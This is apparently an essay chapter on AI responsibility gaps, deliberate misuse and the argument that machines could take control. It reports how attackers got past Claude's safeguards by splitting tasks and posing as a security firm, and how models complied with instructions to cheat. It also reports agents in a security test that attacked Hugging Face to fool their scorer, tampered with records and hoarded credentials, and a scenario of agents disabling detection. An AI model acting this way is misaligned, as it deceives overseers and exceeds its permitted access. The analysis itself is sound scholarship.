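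This gives the baker's family somebody to question, which is much of what Sparrow wanted. It helps less in Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers. A commander who had taken every reasonable precaution would owe their relatives an explanation, but he wouldn't be a war criminal, even though somebody or something had deliberately killed prisoners.

### Is there a gap, and is it bad?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists and opposes both the people who want to halt AI because of it and those who want to bridge it. Danaher (2022) summarizes the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting object of blame either, then it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame, so there is still no gap.

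He is surely right that we shouldn't invent a culprit. But unlike a landslide, a military machine is there because people chose to use it. When an army replaces a pilot with a machine, it removes someone who would have had to answer for a massacre, and the victims can object to that decision even if they agree that nobody is left to blame afterwards. *Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that people routinely hold one another responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control, as with the surgeon and her swab, but objects that he doesn't clearly explain what justifies this.

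Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that the debate has run several problems together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reject Matthias's picture of a single, intractable gap that learning machines created. Bureaucracies and companies were producing harms without culprits long before that. They distinguish these gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
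|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system |
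| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for another. A no-fault fund would compensate the family after the car crash, but it wouldn't help the doctor explain anything. Explainable software might help her, but an explanation a month after the crash doesn't show that anyone could have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest closing the culpability gap by telling particular people about a system's limits and training them to deal with those limits. A commander who has been told that a weapon is unpredictable can't plead ignorance after deploying it.

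They also criticize Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who answered Sparrow in 2016 by pointing out that bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and that we accept this if the builders made the risk as low as technology allows. Engineers have had a long time to learn what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a system that several companies built and whose behaviour changes with new data. Leaving the standard to experts would also let them judge their own work.

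John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. Some choices are tragic because you fail somebody whatever you do. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old may make a defensible choice and still be troubled by the other patient's death. Danaher thinks that giving some of these choices to a machine can sometimes spare people this burden, with less moral harm than giving them to another person.

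The same relief alarmed Norbert Wiener, who compared it to a firing squad's blank cartridges. But Danaher's doctor, unlike an official who starts a war, does nothing wrong, so a machine that takes over her choice doesn't help a wrongdoer escape blame. Even in the hospital, somebody has to decide how much weight the machine gives a patient's age, so the people who set it up make part of the tragic choice.

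### The death of Elaine Herzberg

In practice people often do blame somebody, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the system and the company behind it.

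On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch over the car. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, later reconstructed the last seconds:

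| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification, between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
| 1.2 | It recognized that a collision was imminent but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

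The designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic brakes while its software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, those brakes avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

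Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was checking work messages. The investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

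In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez wasn't innocent, and she had a brake pedal, which gave her more control than people have in the clearest cases of a crumple zone. But Uber should have expected her failure. Almost nobody can watch an empty road for hours while a machine drives and stay ready to act within a second, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert.

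The case is also weak evidence for Matthias's gap. People chose the delay and disabled the brakes, and they could have known the dangers. Many people could be blamed, but each was responsible for only part of the failure, and it was much easier to prosecute a driver with a phone than to work out which engineer or manager had been criminally careless. When a car has no driver, the easiest person to blame may be a remote worker, like the one who wrongly told a Waymo that there were no children near a stopped school bus.

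### Does delegating make people behave worse?

Danaher hopes that delegation will relieve people of guilt they don't deserve, but it might also remove guilt that would have kept them honest. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested something close to this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, September 2025). In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

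Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each result, picking the examples it would learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules and only 12% to 16% of those who set the dial. Picking the examples also led to more cheating than self-reporting. The pattern was similar when people could choose whether to delegate.

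The dial let people profit from a lie without telling one or ordering one. This fits the idea that delegating makes people feel less responsible, though the experiments mainly measured honesty, not what people felt. Participants may also have taken a dial marked "profit" to mean that maximizing profit was allowed. When they wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. So vague instructions may contribute more to cheating than the use of a machine does.

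Language models followed instructions to cheat more often than human agents did. When told to cheat fully in a die-roll task, models complied 93% of the time and humans 42%. In a tax-evasion task, the figures were 61% and 26%. The human agents who refused acted as a check on the person giving the orders. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. Explicitly banning the specific kind of cheating in the user's instructions worked better than a general reminder to be ethical, but usually didn't stop all of it.

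These were small lies for small sums, and nobody knows whether the numbers would be similar when lives are at stake. But the dial has real counterparts. A manager at naviHealth who set a target for the length of patients' stays never had to tell anyone to send a sick patient home early. A commander can likewise tell a weapon to "reduce the threat" in a district without naming the people it will kill. Requiring the commander to write down whom the weapon may attack, and how many bystanders may die, would make it harder for him to avoid thinking about what he is ordering and would leave a record for the court.

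## Deliberate misuse by people

A commander who writes down whom his weapon may attack is at least trying to limit the harm. Other people want to cause harm, and an intelligent machine can help them too. The argument from misuse goes like this:

1. An ability that helps one user helps any other user who can get access to it.
2. Some users mean harm.
3. So building the ability makes some harms more likely, or larger.
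4. So there is a reason not to build it, or to keep it away from those users.

Nobody seriously doubts the second premise. The first relies on *dual use*, which means that the same research or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds the weak points in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank. In biology it can be very hard to tell the two uses apart. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer who had Claude draft a grant application about genes that help certain viruses evade the immune system. The results could help somebody weaken such a virus or keep it dangerous. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of people, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

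Unlike most dual-use tools, however, an AI model can be trained to refuse, though the training works imperfectly. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten of one Iranian user's openly malicious requests, but that the company's safeguards did worse when the user split the work into small pieces across several sessions. So the first premise is roughly true of patient users, but less so of careless ones.

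The argument covers only harm that people intend, so it leaves out agents that act harmfully without being told to. It also doesn't settle whether a developer is to blame for what a user does.

### Criminals, foreign states and rulers at home

A fraudster and a secret police force might use the same model, but the same remedy won't stop both.

Criminals and other individuals usually depend on someone else's AI system. The company that runs it can refuse their requests, check who they are and close their accounts, and the police can arrest them. A state that attacks another country has engineers, money and front companies, and its spies rarely face arrest. It may also have its own model. Refusals slow such a state down a little, but the main protection is for its targets to improve their defences. Developers also need to stop it from stealing their models.

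A government or company that uses AI to seize or keep power at home is harder to stop, because it may be a lawful customer or even own the model. A government can also write the rules about who gets access. The restraints are courts, elections, a free press and employees who can say no.

### How to calculate the added risk

*Uplift* is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. The added risk from a new system is then roughly

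$$R = N \times \Delta p \times H,$$

where $N$ is the number of actors who would try, $\Delta p$ is the change in each one's chance of success, and $H$ is the harm from each success. Suppose some people want to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom, and each success costs $1 million. The figures are invented:

| Who tries | How many | Chance without the system | Chance with it | Extra successes | Added harm |
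|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 2,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 10 | $10 million |
| Professional gangs | 5 | 40% | 80% | 2 | $2 million |

The amateurs cause five times as much added harm as the gangs because there are so many of them, even though the system doubles the gangs' chance of success and barely changes any one amateur's. A developer who tests only whether a model turns a novice into an expert could miss this harm.

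This result assumes that every successful attack does the same damage. If a gang's attack does ten times as much damage as an amateur's, the gangs add $20 million in damage, more than the amateurs do. The system may also tempt people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. Another 1,000 amateurs with a 1.5% chance each would add 15 successes, more than the system adds by helping the original 2,000.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

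Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people a model and comparing them with people who don't have one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. About half had only the internet. The others also had the leading language models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

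Four of the 77 people with the models finished the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of the people with the models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed significance. The researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

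This is weak evidence that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial this size would be very unlikely to detect the change among the amateurs in the table, since reliably telling 1% from 1.5% takes nearly 8,000 people in each group.

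The models in the trial are also old now. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at troubleshooting lab problems. But the trial's models had also done well on biology tests. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells either.

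Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models couldn't give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so how much they would help a novice is unknown.

### Misuse that has already happened

In computer crime, the model can do the work itself, so the user's lack of skill matters less. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a few. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, while the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got around Claude's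 training by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless and telling Claude it worked for a security firm. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

A state group might have broken into the same organizations with human hackers, so the campaign doesn't show how much Claude raised the group's chance of success. It does show that Claude saved a lot of labour, which lets the same group attack more targets. Anthropic now measures uplift partly by the speed and scale of an operation, which makes sense when the attacker is a spy agency that would have broken into some targets anyway.

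The saving probably matters more to people who could never have hired a team. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, two Chinese undergraduates ran an automated operation that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate the machines rather than in technical skill.

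Fraud benefits from scale even more. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps and advertising them as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation required little intelligence, but hiring people to hold all of them would have been expensive.

These accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases, and it can only report the ones it caught. The accounts show that misuse happens and that some of it is serious, but not how much of it would have happened anyway.

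OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated on 1 September as its first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. During one test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws.

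The designation is based on what Astra can do, not on what criminals have done with it. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, and planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. When OpenAI tested whether the model could be tricked into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In the formula, Astra could make $\Delta p$ large, and OpenAI is trying to keep $N$ small.

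### Keeping power with fewer people

Someone who wants to take over a country, or keep control of it, needs help from many people. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch a country of 16 million. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler has to worry that the people who do this work might leak information or stay at home.

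Machines could replace many of the people who carry out surveillance. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that could intercept communications on all of the country's mobile networks.

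In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a leader could staff a government or an army with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could also hide a loyalty to itself in a model that the army later relies on, or a small group could keep the strongest abilities for itself. That last possibility can begin without a conspiracy, because a company has its best model before its customers do. On 7 August, several weeks before customers could use Astra, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model might have reached the Critical level.

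Nobody has taken over a country this way, and software can't yet do most of what soldiers do in the streets. The evidence so far is about surveillance, and it is already hard to dismiss. A model might also refuse orders, as the KGB men did. But in cheating experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, models obeyed dishonest instructions far more often than people did, and the owner of a model can retrain one that refuses.

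### Defenders, public information and concentrated power

Anthropic argued that it should keep building models that people can use for attacks because the same abilities are crucial for defence, and its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the espionage campaign. This is a good argument for software, since a company can search its own code for flaws before thieves do, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. But a small clinic may keep using the unrepaired version for years.

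The argument that defenders also benefit is weaker for biology. A model that helps someone make a virus more dangerous doesn't also produce a vaccine, and a vaccine has to reach millions of people, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. The argument is also weak for fraud, since the people deceived on dating apps had no machine checking whether their matches were real. Even where defenders do gain, this is mainly a reason to give the ability to them rather than to everyone.

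Another reply is that the dangerous information was already available. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested almost exactly this, because its control group had the ordinary internet. The models made no clear difference to how many people finished, which gives the reply some support for novices using mid-2025 models. But it doesn't apply to the espionage campaign, where Claude did most of the work itself rather than only providing information.

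The objection that restriction concentrates power is harder to answer. Suppose a newspaper wants to find out whether its government has broken into its phones. If only approved customers can use the best security tools, the newspaper has to convince a company, possibly a foreign one, that it is a legitimate defender, and that company may want contracts from the same government. So a rule that keeps these tools from criminals can also help a ruler stay in power.

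Even if everyone had the same model, a government with large data centres could run a million copies while a newspaper ran a few, so wide access protects people less than it seems to. It would help more if outsiders could inspect how governments and companies use the strongest systems, and if no single office could use them in secret.

### Openly released models

Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, because its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists the usual advantages: people can adapt such models to their needs and collaborate more easily. No company can take an open model away from its users, either. But users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't close their accounts or see what they are doing. If the release turns out to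 be a mistake, nobody can recall the copies.

The British institute and its American counterpart tested one of these models, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that the model helped with offensive cyber work without objecting, although it was well behind the leading American models.

A restriction on closed models can work only until open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newest estimate, found on 16 October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the cyber performance of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found a smaller gap in general ability, averaging four months between January and May. The two cyber estimates used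 different tests and models, so we can't tell from them whether the gap is still shrinking.

If open models stay six to seven months behind, one will match Astra's cyber ability in about March or April 2027. Restricting Astra would therefore give defenders about half a year. That helps if they use it to find and repair flaws, but it is very little time to prepare for a new disease.

The lag also affects how to judge a particular release, which should be compared with what people could already download the day before. The first open model to reach a new level of capability may add a lot of risk, while the tenth adds little. A developer who says that similar models are already available should therefore have to show that they are similar.

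People can also get unauthorized access to closed models. One reseller gave scientists covert access to Claude, and Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026. The operator was back within days, and when Claude would refuse a request, the service sent it to a more permissive model. One company's restrictions can therefore fail when another company doesn't impose them.

### Not building, not releasing or restricting access

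For most abilities, the argument from misuse supports restricting access at most. A model that writes persuasive letters will help some fraudsters, but it also helps many honest people, and the company can close the fraudsters' accounts. For models that find software flaws, the evidence favours giving defenders access first and everyone else access after the repairs have had time to spread.

The case against open release is strongest where a single successful attack could kill very many people and the harm couldn't be repaired, as with some biological research. The potential harm is so large that even a tiny uplift across a few hundred people is unacceptable, and the developer can't undo the release if it has misjudged the uplift. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, because its classifiers can't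 reliably detect a user's intent. That seems right, though it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which users to trust.

The risk of deliberate misuse only supports not building an ability when nobody could keep it restricted, or when the people who would control it are the danger. If a developer can't protect a model from thieves, building it comes close to releasing it. If the worry is that a government will spy on its opponents, limiting access to approved users doesn't help if that government decides who is approved.

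## The argument that machines would take control

A thief or a secret police force that misuses a machine still controls it. Alan Turing and many researchers after him worried about machines that nobody would control. A *takeover* is an outcome in which machines, not people, hold decisive power over the future. The argument that superintelligence would lead to one goes like this:

1. Machines can become far more capable than people.
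2. A capable machine with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and to resist people who try to switch it off.
3. We can't reliably give machines the goals we intend.
4. Power follows capability, so machines far more capable than people could take control if they tried.
5. So if people build such machines, they will probably lose control of the future.

Nobody in this story has to be malicious, and the machine doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. (A few people would welcome the outcome, which is a separate dispute.)

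### Can machines get that far ahead?

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said that machines able to learn would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they wouldn't die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. He expected them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel Samuel Butler developed from his newspaper letter.

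I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the war, described how this might happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

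Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first such machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, and each later gain is $r$ times the one before. If $r$ is less than 1, the gains add up to

$$10\% \times (1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{10\%}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ the total gain is 20%, with $r = 0.9$ it is 100%, and if $r$ is 1 or more there is no limit. Nobody has measured $r$. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that AI already speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show whether the next gain will be harder to find than the last. The premise doesn't require an explosion, though, since slow progress could also take machines past people.

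Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, is probably the best-known critic of the takeover argument. In Paris in September he said that language models aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2025 that these models never form a reliable model of the world, and that this is why one can recite the rules of chess and then make an illegal move.

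Both men may be right about language models, but the premise is about machines in general. LeCun is trying to build a different kind of AI that understands the physical world, and if he succeeds, much of his objection will no longer apply.

In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also expects progress to come gradually and in many separate fields, so that no all-powerful AI can appear overnight. Gradual progress would help a great deal, provided people notice the warning signs along the way and act on them.

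### Why a machine would seek power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would seek power only as a means to winning at chess, since it can't win games while it is off and can win more of them with more computers.

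The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that very different goals give a machine the same intermediate aims, such as staying on and getting resources. Suppose a machine puts a value $V$ on finishing its task and expects, with probability $s$, that people will switch it off first. If resistance would work but would cost the machine $c$, then resisting is worthwhile by its own standards when

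$$sV > c.$$

The premise covers "almost any goal" because nothing in the formula depends on what the task is. It may not hold for a task that takes ten minutes, because $s$ is then tiny. It may also not hold when people watch the machine closely, because resistance may fail or leave the machine much worse off.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence doesn't produce a desire to dominate. Animals have that desire because evolution made them compete, and machines have no such history. This is a good reply to people who imagine resentful robots, but it doesn't address Omohundro's robot, which has no desire to dominate either. That robot would seek resources because they help it achieve its goal, just as an official who wants only to eradicate malaria will still fight for a bigger budget.

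A better objection is that many capable machines never reason like this. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for two decades without trying to obtain a second computer, because they can only make chess moves. So the premise holds for machines that pursue goals over long periods and can act in many ways. Companies build such machines because customers will pay for an agent that works on a problem all night.

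### Goals that nobody intended

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely most on the third premise. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow AI models rather than craft them. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and the model ends up with whatever drives happened to produce good scores. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly odd goals that leave no room for people. They conclude that it would kill everyone, either to use the resources we depend on or to stop us from interfering.

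The comparison with evolution proves less than they think, because engineers can inspect what they are building and change their methods partway through, which evolution could not do. Today's models also mostly do what their users ask. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that a system would have to perform reliably in unimportant jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones.

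The usual reply is that a machine with the wrong goals also has reason to pass the tests. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a machine no longer needs to pretend. Taken too far, this reply makes the premise impossible to refute, because good behaviour could never count as evidence against it. Researchers can also look for pretence by reading a model's reasoning or by giving it a chance to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching. The reply is therefore a reason to improve the tests, but it gives no reason to think they are all worthless.

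Even perfect obedience might not protect us. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have made people serve them. If people get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, they start to farm anteaters and release them there to kill. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. If people may take only actions that ants can recognize, the colonies die of a fungus that people could have cured. The gap between us and a superintelligence may never be that wide, but if it is, the machine's best options will be ones that nobody thought to permit or forbid.

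### From capability to power

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Bostrom used this comparison to argue that whoever is more intelligent ends up with the power. He thought the first superintelligence might get far enough ahead to stop every rival.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They call AI a normal technology, but they put electricity in the same category, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish intelligence from power, which depends heavily on what a system can access. The most intelligent person in a prison rarely runs it, because someone else has the keys. Companies already limit which accounts a new employee can use, and they can limit an AI agent in the same way.

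*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. Butler's point that people hand over power one useful step at a time is a better reply. A firm that lets agents approve small purchases saves money, and next year it will save more by letting them approve large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people can stay in control, but the fourth premise depends on whether they will do so when it costs them money, which is much less certain.

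### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work alone, without the internet. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

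METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a stuck agent then left a message where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents ended up exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model.

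In July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR found that most had a stranger reason. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the permitted way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR had AI agents sort the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined at the busiest time:

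| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't have time to check the sorting carefully. (Words like "reason" here refer to what the agents wrote while working. They don't settle whether an agent wants anything in the way that a person does.)

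The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they got the flag, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort didn't improve their scores. This partly supports Marcus, because hundreds of agents carried out a skilful attack while misunderstanding their own situation. But they didn't need an accurate picture of the world to break into Hugging Face's servers.

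The incident is good evidence for the third premise. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and many of them acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as authorization. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. OpenAI hadn't wanted this behaviour or realized how far it would go.

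The second premise also has some support. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started gathering access and login details that might help the group. This closely resembles the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot. But the agents showed less interest in self-preservation than he would have predicted. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, because other agents would learn from them. Some of these agents believed they had already failed their tasks, so they had almost none of the $V$ in the formula above left to protect.

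The incident is much weaker evidence that machines would take control. The agents were trying to pass a test. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. OpenAI had also run the test without many of its usual safeguards, and later found that the instructions and software around its public product could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

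METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. It also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material.

### Leaky sandboxes

LeCun, by contrast, blames leaky sandboxes, the supposedly sealed environments in which companies test agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he thinks that the agents did what their makers designed them to do and that better security would have prevented the trouble.

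He is surely right that a better sandbox would have stopped this attack. But "designed" could refer to what OpenAI told the agents to do or to what its training rewarded, and here the two differed, as the third premise predicts. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

The timeline also bears on LeCun's hope that gradual progress will protect us, because OpenAI had several weeks of warning and made little use of them. A team there saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the company's security alarm didn't go off until 19 July.

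Some critics suspect that stories like this also serve as advertising. Lawfare cites the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. OpenAI does call the incident a "warning shot" and describe its models as powerful in the same announcement. However, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI said it was responsible, and METR's investigators read some of the agents' reasoning themselves. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let the company redact the report.

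One investigator's assessment is much more worried than the report's. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems that would detect it. They then recruit newer, more capable models. The company keeps giving its agents more of the work, and eventually governments and armies depend on them as well. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027.

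Cotra's scenario is useful because it requires only a company that keeps delegating, not new physics or killer robots. But "more than halfway" is an impression, and nobody knows how much a takeover would require. The later steps also require agents to hide from people for months, and Cotra herself says the July agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Agents hiding from their developers to keep running after a task ends would be far stronger evidence of a path to takeover than another break-in.

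### What experts think the odds are

Expertise in building AI evidently doesn't settle how dangerous it is. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, but they disagree about the risk. LeCun is not worried about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Hinton has put the chance of AI causing it within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Bengio warns of "huge dangers" in a November interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

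The largest survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Different groups of respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with different wording about the cause or the date:

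| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
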